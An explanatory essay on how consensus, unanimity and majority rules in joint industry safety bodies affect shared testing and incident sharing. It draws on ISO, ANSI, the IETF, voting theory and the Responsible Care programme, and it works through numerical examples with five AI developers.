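# Consensus and unanimity rules in joint industry safety bodies: effects on shared testing and incident sharing

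## Joint safety bodies and the rules by which they decide

A joint safety body is an organisation that competing firms run together to set safety standards, test products or share reports of accidents, near misses and attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is one example. A body's decision rule sets how much agreement it needs before it can act. Some rules let a bare majority bind every member, while others let a single firm stop the rest from adopting a test or passing on a warning. A charter that provides only for decisions "by consensus" doesn't settle whether one member can block the others, because the laws and procedural texts that define the word disagree on this point.

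Competing firms share some risks. When one firm's product causes an accident, the public and the legislature may blame the whole industry, and every firm can lose sales or face new regulation. But each firm bears the cost of its own prevention work. If it tests a product for two extra months, quicker rivals gain two months of sales. When it discloses a near miss, its competitors learn something useful, and its critics can use the disclosure against it.

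Suppose there are five firms, and careful testing costs the firm that does it 3 units but lowers the expected damage from accidents by 1 unit for each of the five, including the tester. A firm deciding alone would not test, because it would spend 3 units to gain 1. If all five test, each spends 3 and gains 5, for a net gain of 2. But a firm that skips testing while the other four continue would gain 4 and spend nothing, so each has a reason to skip. A joint body offers a solution because each firm can agree to test on condition that the others do too.

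If the five firms are alike, the decision rule hardly matters, because all of them would vote for the bargain. But if testing costs the fifth firm 6 units instead of 3, a bargain that binds everyone leaves that firm 1 unit worse off than no bargain, while the other four still gain 2 each. If the fifth firm can block the bargain, it avoids a loss of 1 unit and the other four forgo 8 in total. If it cannot, it bears that loss under a policy it voted against, and it may leave.

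### What a joint safety body decides

A joint safety body makes at least eight kinds of decision, and it need not use the same rule for all of them. Some concern shared testing, in which other members, the body or an auditor test a member's products under a common protocol. Others concern incident sharing, which means passing reports of accidents, attacks or dangerous findings to the other members.

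| Decision | What one member could do if it had a veto | One alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a member | Keep a rival out | Two-thirds of existing members |
| Choosing a test protocol | Leave everybody without a common test | Two-thirds of members |
| Testing a member's product | Shield its own product, or a partner's | A duty that comes with membership |
| Giving a verdict | Prevent a failing mark | A vote among the testers, without the firm under test |
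| Publishing the verdict | Keep the finding inside the body | Publication after a fixed period unless a majority objects |
| Releasing an incident report | Keep a warning from the other members | Release without the firm's name |
| Sanctioning a member | Protect itself | Two-thirds, with the accused firm not voting |
| Changing the rules | Freeze the charter | A higher majority than for ordinary business |

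Older standards organisations vary their rules in this way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, has a different threshold for almost every step. Under an older edition of its procedures, a simple majority of participating members voting decided ordinary questions, and members could not vote by proxy. Creating a new technical committee required the approval of two-thirds of the national bodies voting, and at least five of those in favour had to intend to take an active part. The new committee then needed a two-thirds vote to set its title and scope. That edition is no longer in force, and ISO/IEC (2026) replaced the separate procedures of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) with a single set.

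ISO still uses different rules for different decisions. According to JISC/JSA (2026), two Japanese standards organisations, the approval of vice-chairs requires a two-thirds majority. A contested post as convenor of a working group goes, after a six-week ballot, to the candidate with the most votes, who may have well under half of them. A 2026 resolution of ISO's management board, as JSA summarise it, covers working groups that several committees run jointly. Their draft can move to the enquiry stage, where the national bodies vote on it, only with the consensus of every participating committee. From that stage on, approval requires at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against.

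A charter's default, which is what happens if the body reaches no decision, matters as much as its voting threshold. Suppose a body has five members and its charter requires unanimity. If test results stay secret unless all five agree to publish them, any one member can keep a result secret. If results are instead published after thirty days unless all five agree to withhold them, any one member can force publication.

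### Decision rules

Under a unanimity rule, every member must vote yes. Under strict consensus, a proposal passes if no member sustains an objection. A member that abstains therefore blocks a proposal under unanimity but not under strict consensus. A majority rule requires more than half of the votes, and a qualified majority requires a larger share, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. A veto is one member's power to stop a decision. Every member has a veto under unanimity and strict consensus, and a charter can also grant one to particular members by name.

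If a body has *n* members and a proposal needs *q* yes votes to pass, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it. In a body of five, majority rule means *q* = 3, so three members are needed to block. A two-thirds rule means *q* = 4, because two-thirds of five is 3.33, and two members can block. Under unanimity *q* = 5, and one member can block. A member is pivotal when its vote changes the outcome, given how the others vote. In a body of five, this happens under majority rule when the other four split two against two, and under unanimity only when the other four all vote yes.

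An opt-out lets a measure pass over a member's objection without binding that member. In the example of the five firms, the fifth firm, with its cost of 6, could stay out while the other four test. Each of the four would pay 3 and gain 4, and the fifth would gain 4 and pay nothing. All five would be better off than with no agreement. But every firm would rather be the one that stays out, and the body may have no way to check which of them really faces the high cost.

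Charters also differ in what the required fraction is measured against, and this can matter more than the fraction itself. Suppose that in a body of five, two members vote yes, one votes no and two abstain. The motion passes if the charter requires a majority of the yes and no votes, but fails if it requires a majority of all members.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Passes, 2 to 1 |
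| Majority of all members | Fails, because 3 must vote yes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Passes, with exactly two-thirds |
| ISO's two tests (two-thirds for, at most a quarter against) | Fails, because a third voted against |
| Majority of votes cast, with an opt-out | Passes, and leaves the objector free |
| Consensus in the strict sense | Fails if the objector persists |
| Unanimity | Fails |

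ISO designed its two tests for ballots of many national bodies. In a club of five, abstentions can give a single objector a veto that the rule doesn't mention. With two members abstaining, the one vote against was a third of the votes cast, which exceeded the limit of a quarter and blocked the proposal. If one of the abstaining members had voted yes, the vote against would have been exactly a quarter, and the proposal would have passed. A small organisation should work through the possible votes before copying a qualified majority rule from a large one.

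### What the written definitions require

The word "consensus" is harder to define than any of these fractions. A useful case for comparing the texts is one in which four of five developers back a test protocol and the fifth keeps objecting that the tests would delay its next release.

The most widely used definition of consensus comes from ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), or Guide 2, a vocabulary that its publishers reviewed and confirmed in 2024. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, reproduces the definition in full in its entry *consensus* (2013). It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", together with a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.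 An objection therefore blocks consensus only if it is sustained, concerns a substantial issue, and comes from an important part of those affected.

The definition gives no measure of importance, so it is unclear whether the fifth developer meets the last condition. A single national body among several dozen would probably not qualify, but one developer among five is a fifth of the membership and may hold a far larger share of the market. The same wording that leaves a lone objector powerless in a large body can therefore give it a veto in a small one.

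American practice makes it easier for the four to go ahead. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, asks in its Essential Requirements for substantial agreement among the interests that a standard directly and materially affects. This means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, along with an effort to resolve objections. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has a similar rule. Its *Revised Circular A-119* (2020), the archived copy of a 2016 revision, defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity" and requires the body to consider comments and objections through fair, impartial, open and transparent processes. Both texts give the fifth developer a hearing but not a veto.

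The circular has practical force because federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in place of standards written only for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Besides using the right voting rule, a body that produces such standards must open its procedures to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, give participants access to each other's objections, and provide an impartial process for procedural appeals. A closed group of five developers would have trouble meeting the openness and balance requirements even if it decided everything unanimously. Agencies could still use its standards when no suitable consensus standard exists, but those standards would lack the preference that the circular gives to consensus standards.

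The Negotiated Rulemaking Act, by contrast, makes unanimity the default. It lets a federal agency convene a committee of affected parties to draft a proposed regulation, and in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that procedure (5 U.S.C. 562), consensus means "unanimous concurrence among the interests represented". The committee can instead agree to accept a general but not unanimous concurrence, or agree on another definition. The statute defines an "interest" as multiple parties with a similar point of view or a similar stake. If the fifth developer belongs to the same interest as the other four, its objection is a disagreement within that interest. If it belongs to a separate interest, such as developers who release their models openly, and that interest shares the objection, the proposal is blocked unless the committee has changed the definition of consensus. The statute's definition does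 not specify how much agreement that change requires. A charter for a joint safety body would have to specify this, because a member that benefits from unanimity has good reason to insist that the rule can only be changed unanimously.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, works by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick 2014), published as RFC 7282, explains the principles behind this practice without changing any procedure. The chair of a working group should ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. The group then examines the reasons. Sometimes it changes the design, and sometimes the objector concedes that the matter was one of taste. If neither happens, the chair may declare rough consensus despite the objection, after judging that the group has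 truly considered it and has good grounds for going ahead. The objector is owed an explanation and can appeal.

The number of people on each side is not supposed to play any part in judging rough consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, about a hundred participants support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. Nobody answers the warning, so there is not even rough consensus. In another, an objector whose point has already been answered recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to repeat it. They have nothing to add when the chair asks for their reasons, and the chair may override all of them. Resnick acknowledges that the IETF has not always understood the term this way. An earlier guideline described rough consensus as the dominant view of the group, and a later one stated that 51% does not qualify and that "99% is better than rough".

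By this standard the fifth developer's complaint about its release date looks weak. The group can weigh a delay and accept it, and the chair could well declare rough consensus over the complaint. If the same developer had argued that the protocol gives outside testers a way to steal the models, and the others had ignored the point, four votes in favour would not have been enough. The method depends on distinguishing a defect in a proposal from a dislike of it, which is easier for a data format than for a dispute over how much caution is justified.

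### Own consent and the collective veto

Much of what a joint safety body handles belongs to its members, including their models, logs and incident reports. A firm may reasonably insist that nobody test its unreleased model or circulate its incident report without its agreement. Own consent is a member's right to refuse the use of its own data or model. It differs from a veto over what the whole body does, although a single charter clause can easily grant both.

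Under a rule of own consent, a developer can withhold its model from a round of shared testing and the body can still test the other four, but if the same developer uses a collective veto against the protocol, the body can't test any models. With incident reports, own consent lets the firm that had the incident keep its account to itself, while a collective veto lets any member stop a report that another firm wants to send, perhaps because the report would draw attention to a weakness they share. Own consent protects particular things that a member owns, whereas an opt-out releases the member from a duty that the others have taken on, such as a minimum period of testing.

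A member's right to refuse consent for the use of its own material can become a veto over the whole group if the others cannot proceed without that material. Standards bodies face this problem with patents. A firm can refuse to license a patented technique, and if the common standard relies on that technique, the refusal stops everyone who wants to follow the standard. Under the OMB circular, a standard that includes patented technology counts as a voluntary consensus standard only if the body has a policy on such patents. These policies often oblige owners to license on non-discriminatory terms, either royalty-free or at a reasonable rate. The owner thus consents in advance and in general terms, before it knows how much a refusal would be worth. Joint safety bodies face the same problem when an incident exposes a fault in software that several members use, because the first firm to find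 the fault controls a warning that the others need. They can likewise have members commit on joining to release certain kinds of report.

### Hard cases

The effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. If the rule requires every member to vote yes, an abstention blocks the measure. Under strict consensus it does not, because an abstaining member sustains no objection. Many bodies describe a vote of four to none with one abstention as unanimous, which means they require unanimity only among the members who vote. This weaker rule allows a member that wants to avoid blame to let a measure through without endorsing it. That option may be useful to a firm whose lawyers dislike any recorded support for a safety threshold.

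Strict consensus treats a silent member as one that does not object, so a chair can move fast by circulating a text with a deadline. Josey, in guidance for an industry consortium, gives the opposite instruction: "Do not interpret silence as agreement, and do not permit others to do so". Josey wants decisions stable enough that no sizeable group of members will reopen them. Resnick goes further and holds that a proposal met with complete apathy has no useful consensus behind it. Resnick also does not count it as consensus when an objector gives up from exhaustion, or when two members trade away their objections to each other's proposals, since the faults they pointed out are still there. Silence is a serious worry for a safety body because a firm that never engaged with a test protocol may turn out, when its own model is due for testing, never to have meant to apply it. Under its older procedures,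 ISO registered a national body's vote for or against a proposed new committee only if the body gave a reason.

A body that lets its chair declare consensus over a standing objection is no longer using strict consensus. Resnick defends the practice on the ground that full consensus would let one intransigent person stop everything by repeating "No!". The objector loses the veto but gets a reasoned answer and can appeal. Whether this is a fair exchange depends heavily on who the chair is. IETF chairs use their own technical judgement, and Resnick accepts that a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal. In a body of five rivals, a chair employed by one member would rule on competitors' objections, and there may be nobody neutral to hear the appeal. A body that small needs an outside chair and appeal panel to use rough consensus.

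A fallback vote affects how a consensus body decides even if the vote is never held. Suppose a charter calls for consensus but lets a two-thirds majority decide after sixty days. If four of five members agree, they have little reason to concede much to the fifth, because they can wait and outvote it. The fifth knows this and may settle early for a small concession. The body then records a consensus, although it has in effect followed the two-thirds rule after a period of discussion. Negotiated rulemaking has a different fallback. According to the purpose clause in the U.S. Code's *Negotiated Rulemaking Procedure*, the committee is meant to enhance the agency's ordinary rulemaking process, and if the committee fails, the agency can still write the rule itself. A member who holds out therefore risks getting the agency's version, whereas in a private body with no fallback, failure to agree leaves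 everything as it was.

A member that threatens to leave has no formal veto, since the others can go on without it, but the threat can work like one. In the opening example with five identical firms, each gains 2 units when all of them test. If one leaves and stops testing, the remaining four gain only 1 unit each, so to keep it they would accept any concession that costs each of them less than 1 unit. The threat is believable because the departing firm would gain 4 units from the others' testing and pay nothing. If a second firm left, the remaining three would only break even. A body can weaken such threats by reserving something valuable for members, such as access to incident reports. A large member's influence depends on what the body would be worth without it, which a majority rule does not show.

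### Five developers and one standard

In a second, simpler example, five AI developers in a joint safety body have to decide how many weeks of shared testing a new model must undergo before release. The number will apply to all five. Developer A wants 2 weeks, B wants 4, C wants 6, D wants 8 and E wants 10. Each has one vote.

If the body adopts a standard of *x* weeks and a developer wants *w* weeks, the developer's dissatisfaction is |*x* − *w*|. A standard of 4 weeks is exactly what B wants, 2 weeks from what A and C each want, and 6 weeks from what E wants. C would be equally dissatisfied with 4 weeks and with 8, and would prefer either to 10. The voting is the same whether developers want different standards because they see the danger differently or because their commercial positions differ. E, for example, might have slow releases and little to lose from a long wait.

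Real standards have more than one dimension, and firms do not readily reveal their true preferences. The example ignores these complications to isolate the effect of the decision rule. It also doesn't specify the default if the five developers fail to agree, which could be no shared testing or an earlier standard of a different length. A developer voting on a proposal of 6 weeks has to compare it with that default as well as with its own ideal.

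## Why competitors ask for a veto before they join

A firm deciding whether to join a joint safety body has to guess how often the other members will outvote it and how much each defeat will hurt it. Developer A wants 2 weeks of testing while its four rivals want between 4 and 10, so it can expect to lose often. With a veto, it can join without risking a duty it does not want. Economists have defended unanimity on similar grounds since 1896, when the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for it in taxation.

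Wicksell's premise is that people approve a measure only if they expect it to leave them no worse off, so a unanimity rule blocks any measure that someone expects to lose from. Voters can get more measures passed by adjusting who pays for them. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, credit Wicksell with observing that some spending programmes would fail to win even a majority under the usual taxes, yet would pass quickly under "relative unanimity", a rule close to full unanimity.

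The same adjustment could win over the high-cost fifth firm, which would otherwise veto the testing bargain because it stood to lose 1 unit while the other four gained 2 each. If each of the four paid it half a unit, the fifth firm would come out 1 unit ahead and the others would still gain 1.5 each. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of the book, makes the general point that if bargaining cost nothing, any measure that did more good than harm could win every vote, because the winners could compensate the losers.

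### The price of protection

Buchanan and Tullock base their theory of voting rules on the fact that bargaining takes time and effort, which they call decision costs. Let *k* be the number of votes a body needs to act. Decision costs, D(*k*), rise with *k*. External costs, E(*k*), are what a member expects to lose from decisions that others take against its interests. They fall as *k* rises and reach zero under unanimity. A rational member prefers the rule that minimizes E(*k*) + D(*k*).

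The table applies this method to a five-member body, using invented figures. Routine decisions might be about the format of test reports, and sensitive ones might be about releasing a member's trade secrets.

| Votes required | D(*k*) | E(*k*), routine | Total, routine | E(*k*), sensitive | Total, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 36 | 37 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 30 | 32 |
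| 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

On these figures, the member wants a four-vote rule for routine matters and unanimity for sensitive ones. It can also stay out. If it would lose 14 units in each area without a joint body, it will accept joint control of routine matters under any rule requiring at least two votes, but joint control of sensitive matters only with a veto. If it would lose 16 units instead of 12 from haggling under unanimity, it would keep sensitive matters out of the body. A veto can therefore make members willing to hand over more matters, as long as they would lose less from haggling than from having no joint body.

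Decision costs rise sharply when a rule requires every vote, because no member can then be replaced. Under a three-vote rule, if one member demands too much, the others turn to someone else. Under unanimity they need every member's vote, and Buchanan and Tullock expect stubborn members to be rewarded. The fifth firm in the testing example needs 1 unit to break even, but the other four would gain 8 between them, so it can hold out for nearly all of that. Later bargaining theory supports the worry. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) let players announce in advance that they will reject any offer below some threshold. They find that under unanimity an inefficient outcome is always possible, and that efficient ones exist only when the group is small enough and the announcements are likely enough to bind.

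*The Calculus of Consent* assumes that people choose a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on, and it concedes that its reasoning weakens where members can foresee permanent coalitions. The assumption fits a club of competitors badly, because a member such as Developer A can foresee such a coalition. If Developer A always wants less testing than its rivals do, majority rule will harm its interests far more than theirs, and it will press for a veto long after they have stopped caring about one. A firm's demand for a veto may therefore show only that it expects to be in the minority.

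### The bias towards the default

A member can lose when the others impose a measure it opposes or block one it wants. Unanimity prevents the first kind of loss but makes the second much more common, so it favours the default. Rae (1969) concluded in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* that simple majority is the best rule for an individual who minds both losses equally, and Michael Taylor proved this in the same year.

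A body of five is small enough to check by hand. If each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, an average member can expect these results in 32 votes.

| Votes required | Measures imposed on it | Measures it wanted but lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Each member favours 16 of the 32 proposals, so a member under unanimity loses all but one of the measures that it wants.

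This result assumes that an imposed measure does as much harm as a blocked one. With five members, a three-vote rule remains best until an imposed measure does 1.5 times as much harm as a blocked one. A four-vote rule is best between 1.5 and four times as much harm, and unanimity is best only above that. Forced disclosure of a model's inner workings might exceed the four-times threshold for some developers, but a common template for incident reports almost certainly would not.

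Buchanan and Tullock counted blocked measures, or "bargains that are never made," among decision costs, and they relied on compensation to keep them rare. Rae's objection is therefore strongest in a body whose members cannot compensate each other, whether because they have no money to distribute or because nobody can verify how much an objector would lose. Unanimity's bias toward the status quo works against testing only if the default is no testing.

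Treibich (2023) finds that a simple majority is the best rule for a single vote, but that a larger majority can be best when the same members vote repeatedly. They can then develop a habit of unanimous approval even though their preferences never coincide.

### When nobody can compel the loser

Both arguments so far assume that members obey the vote. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) drops that assumption. In its model, a new issue arises in each period, and each member privately learns whether it would gain or lose if everyone acted. The members vote, and then each decides whether to carry out the result. The measure works only if every member carries it out, and if any member defects, cooperation ends permanently.

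Suppose complying with a measure leaves an outvoted member 3 units worse off now, net of any benefit from the measure, and continued cooperation is worth 1 unit to it in every later period. Its discount factor, δ, is the value today of a unit received next period. All future cooperation is then worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. The member complies only if this is at least 3, which requires δ ≥ 0.75.

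A firm's discount factor may be low because the firm is impatient, because it might leave the market before the next period, or because decisions are far apart. A firm that values a unit received next year at 0.6 of a unit today would defy a body that takes one such decision a year. If the body took one every quarter, with the same stakes each time, the discount factor between decisions would be about 0.88, and the firm would comply.

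Unanimity needs no such condition, because no member ever has to carry out a measure it voted against. It is the best rule that members can sustain if they care too little about the future. A compromise between majority and unanimity doesn't help. Suppose five firms are each equally likely to gain 3 or lose 3 from any measure, independently of the others. Under a three-vote rule, the body is worth about 0.56 units a period to each firm, and an outvoted firm complies if its discount factor is at least 0.84. Under a four-vote rule, an outvoted firm still loses 3 by complying, but the body passes fewer useful measures and is worth only 0.375, so the required discount factor rises to 0.89.

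Maggi and Morelli show that like-minded firms are better able to keep a majority rule, even though they would also rarely use a veto under unanimity. If the five firms nearly always wanted the same thing, the body would be worth close to 1.5 units a period to each, and a discount factor of about 0.67 would be enough to get an occasionally outvoted firm to comply. Firms that often disagree get less from the body, so they have less reason to obey it.

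If a court or a contract can make outvoted members comply, the discount factor no longer matters. Let *G* be what a supporter gains from a measure and *L* what an opponent loses. The best rule for *N* members then requires *N* × *L*/(*L* + *G*) votes, rounded up. With five members and equal gains and losses, this comes to 2.5, so the best rule requires three votes. Unanimity is best only if the loss is more than four times the gain, the same figure as in Rae's argument. Partial enforcement also helps. If defection carried a penalty of 2 units, an outvoted member in the original example would save only 1 unit by defecting, and a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough to make it comply.

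This argument for unanimity applies only partly to a joint safety body, because companies can sign binding contracts with each other, which sovereign states mostly cannot do. How far it applies depends on whether the body can detect a breach and lawfully punish it. Competition law may prevent such punishment, since it often restricts the penalties rival firms can attach to a collective agreement.

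For some discount factors, the best arrangement in the model combines unanimity on high-stakes issues, where the temptation to defect is greatest, with majority rule on technical ones. As a body attracts more members, it may become valuable enough for majority rule to hold, so Maggi and Morelli predict moves from unanimity to majority but never the reverse. They cite ISO, which gave up unanimity in the 1970s. They also suspect that if some members have less to lose from a break-up than others, the best rule would give a veto to those members alone. In a similar model, Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, finds that the best stationary arrangement amounts to a set of voting weights.

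### Agreeing to found the body

Maggi and Morelli assume that firms outside a body get little benefit from it. That assumption often fails for safety work, because a firm that does no testing still benefits when its rivals have fewer accidents. A firm may therefore want a veto over the body's founding for another reason, to avoid committing itself while others stay out.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested this situation in the laboratory. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, the players first announced whether they were willing to join an organisation that would punish any member who did not contribute everything to a common fund. The willing players then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them accepted. Finally, all four players chose their contributions. Players who stayed out shared in the fund but could not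 be punished.

Suppose four players each hold 10 units, and every unit put into a shared fund returns 0.4 units to each of them. If three join an organisation and contribute everything, each member receives 12 units before the organisation's running costs, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. The fourth player, who stays out, also receives 12 and keeps its original 10. Under the standard assumption that people care only about their own payoff, the likely result is the smallest organisation that makes its members better off, which here has three members.

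By the final rounds of the experiment, between 70% and 100% of groups had an organisation, and about three-quarters of the organisations that formed included all four players. Contributions were higher and steadier than in control groups that could not form one. But players often voted down an organisation that let someone benefit without contributing, even when they would have been better off accepting it. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a concern for fairness, and point out that it makes attempts to form an organisation more likely to fail.

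The players used their vetoes mainly to insist on full membership. This supports a veto at the founding stage but gives little support for a continuing one, because members had no further say over their duties once an organisation existed. The main treatments varied the return on contributions, not the acceptance rule, so they don't show how many organisations would have formed under a majority vote.

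A minimum participation clause, under which the charter takes effect only when a stated number of firms have signed, can protect founders in the same way. Among the five identical firms of the opening example, a firm that expects the other four to test regardless does better by staying out. If the charter needs all five signatures, a firm gains nothing by staying out and 2 units by signing, so each firm signs. But the required number can be set too high. If the fifth firm's costs are 6 units, it can stop the whole project under a five-signature clause, whereas a four-signature clause lets the others go ahead and gain 1 unit each.

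Other experiments are less encouraging about voluntary institutions. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition that required members to take full account of the benefits they could bring each other. According to *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of such experiments, groups tend to cooperate more under institutions they have chosen than under ones imposed on them. But a significant share of players fail to set one up, and those players often do poorly. The survey attributes these failures mainly to the cost of the institution, remaining chances to free-ride and a lack of opportunities to learn. Laboratory players have no customers or secrets, so the experiments are better evidence of the motives for refusing to join than of how often real firms would refuse.

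### Which firms a veto attracts

A safety body that attracts many members may still attract the wrong ones. Suppose the reputation a firm gains from membership is worth 2 units to it, and strict testing costs a careful firm 1 unit and a careless firm 5. If testing is compulsory, the careful firm joins and gains 1, while the careless firm would lose 3 and stays away. If every member has a veto over members' duties, the careless firm can join, block the testing and keep the full 2 units. Economists call this adverse selection, because the terms of membership attract the firms that other members least want. Once the public notices, membership does little for any firm's reputation.

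The best-known evidence comes from the chemical industry. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a period that included the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 member firms, created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. These specified which functions firms had to perform and which specialists they had to employ, but each firm set its own pollution targets.

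The association enforced the programme gently, and a member of its board described the method as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. Unlike INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, the association did not require outside verification. When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

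King and Lenox compared firms that took part with firms that did not, to see who joined and how membership changed their conduct. They tested whether meetings, shared norms and embarrassment in front of other chief executives would be enough to make laggards comply, or whether poor performers would join to shield themselves from criticism and members would adopt the codes on paper without following them. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong social pressure within an industry, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

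In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on that study and his work with King to identify adverse selection, shirking by members and free riding by outsiders as the main obstacles to self-regulation. Nash has also described how an association that polices its members risks driving them away, because a firm can enjoy much of what the association achieves, such as the results of its lobbying, without belonging to it. She finds codes of conduct mainly in industries that the public already distrusts.

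Responsible Care later changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, who defended the programme against Lenox's criticism, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Lenox accepted that the industry had become cleaner, but attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. King's later account, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, mentions a federal report that credited their research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He adds that successful programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks. The findings of 2000 therefore describe an early, lenient version of Responsible Care in one country. *Voluntary Codes*, a book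 on private governance, notes that in many other countries a chemical firm could belong to the national association without adopting the programme.

The evidence from Responsible Care does not bear directly on vetoes, because no member of the association had the right to block a code on its own. But as under a unanimity rule, a reluctant firm could belong without changing much. It could neglect a duty the association had adopted, whereas a firm with a veto could prevent the duty from being adopted at all. Vetoing is more visible than neglect, since a firm has to veto a test in front of its rivals, and this may deter some careless firms from trying.

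### A small strict club or a broad weak one

Founders who can't get every firm to accept strict duties must either leave some firms out or ask less of everyone. With the five identical firms, a strict club of four leaves each member with a net gain of 1. If all five join and each does half as much testing, each spends 1.5 units on testing and gains 2.5, so the net gain is again 1. The four founders do equally well either way, but the strict club lowers the expected damage to each firm by 4 units, compared with only 2.5 for the broad one.

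The strict club looks better for safety, but its founders might refuse to set it up if they resent a free-riding outsider as much as players in the laboratory experiments did. Reserving some benefits for members would lessen that resentment. The founders can also admit the fifth firm later, on terms the first four have already agreed on, so it has no chance to bargain over them.

The comparison changes if the firm outside is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose full testing by this fifth firm would lower the damage to every firm by *x* units instead of 1. The broad club then achieves (4 + *x*)/2, which exceeds the strict club's 4 only when *x* is greater than 4. On these assumptions, weakening the duties to bring in a reluctant firm is worthwhile if its products are more than four times as dangerous as any other firm's and it will do half of full testing. A firm that joined only for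 the reputation would do less, and the founders would have halved their own testing without getting the expected testing in return.

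## How one member's veto sets the level of a common standard

Whether unanimity yields the "lowest common denominator", as its critics often say, depends on the default. The term means the standard that the least willing member would choose. If developers A to E want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks of shared testing respectively, the lowest common denominator is A's 2 weeks.

### The five-developer example solved

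Suppose there is no shared testing without an agreement, so the default is 0 weeks. A wants 2 weeks and will accept any standard up to 4, since 4 is no further from 2 than the default is. The others would accept more, and B would go as high as 8. No member wants less than 2 weeks, so unanimity gives a standard between 2 and 4. A would propose 2 if it could make a final offer, while E would propose 4, or slightly less to make sure of A's vote.

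Under majority rule, the tests would last 6 weeks, because C, D and E prefer 6 to any lower number, and A, B and C prefer it to any higher number. A's veto therefore shortens the tests by 2 to 4 weeks.

Now suppose a law sets the period at 5 weeks unless the developers agree on another. A and B would lose from a longer period, and C, D and E would lose from a shorter one, so the developers would not unanimously agree to any change, although a majority would move to 6 weeks.

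Finally, suppose that nobody may release a model until all five developers agree on a standard, and that each dislikes being blocked as much as a standard of 12 weeks. E is now the hardest to please. It wants 10 weeks, so failed talks are only as bad for it as a standard that is 2 weeks off, and it rejects anything below 8. Since all five prefer 10 weeks to anything longer, unanimity produces a standard between 8 and 10 weeks. Even A votes for 8 weeks, because it likes being blocked even less.

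| Default | Unanimity | Four votes of five | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks (no shared testing) | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 6 |
| 5 weeks (set by law) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 weeks (no release without agreement) | 8 to 10 | 4 to 8 | 6 |

The table assumes that members can keep proposing changes until no proposal has enough votes to pass.

Under unanimity, any default between 2 and 10 weeks stays in place, because every possible change would leave at least one developer worse off. The same five members can therefore end up with a standard of 2 weeks or of 10, depending on the default. The complaint that unanimity produces the lowest common denominator is often right in practice, because a new body usually starts with no standard.

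A weak law can lower the highest standard that members could agree on unanimously, which is 4 weeks without a law. If the law sets the default at 1 week, failure to agree leaves A only 1 week short of the 2 weeks it wants, so A will accept no more than 3. If the law sets the default at 2 weeks, A already has what it wants and vetoes every increase, so the standard stays at 2. To be sure of improving on the best voluntary outcome, the law would have to require more than 4 weeks.

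Making the default bad for everyone has the opposite effect, because it weakens every veto. If a ban on releases were as bad as 20 weeks of testing rather than 12, it would be 10 weeks from what E wants, and E would accept any standard the others might propose. The agreed standard could then be anywhere from 2 to 10 weeks.

### Payments, tiers and packages

With side payments, a body that requires unanimity can agree on a standard beyond A's limit. Suppose each week between the standard and the one a developer prefers costs that developer 1 unit of money, and the group has provisionally settled on 4 weeks. Moving to 6 weeks would cost A and B 2 units each and gain C, D and E 2 units each. C, D and E can pay A and B 4 units in total and keep 2. Moving from 6 to 8 weeks would cost A, B and C 6 units in total and gain D and E only 4, so the group stops at 6 weeks, the same standard a majority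 would have chosen.

Side payments and majority voting lead to different standards when one developer has much more at stake. If each week costs A 3 units instead of 1, moving from 4 weeks to 6 costs A and B a total of 8 units and brings the others only 6. With side payments the standard stays at 4 weeks, while a majority still imposes 6. Side payments take account of A's higher cost, but they also give A a reason to exaggerate it.

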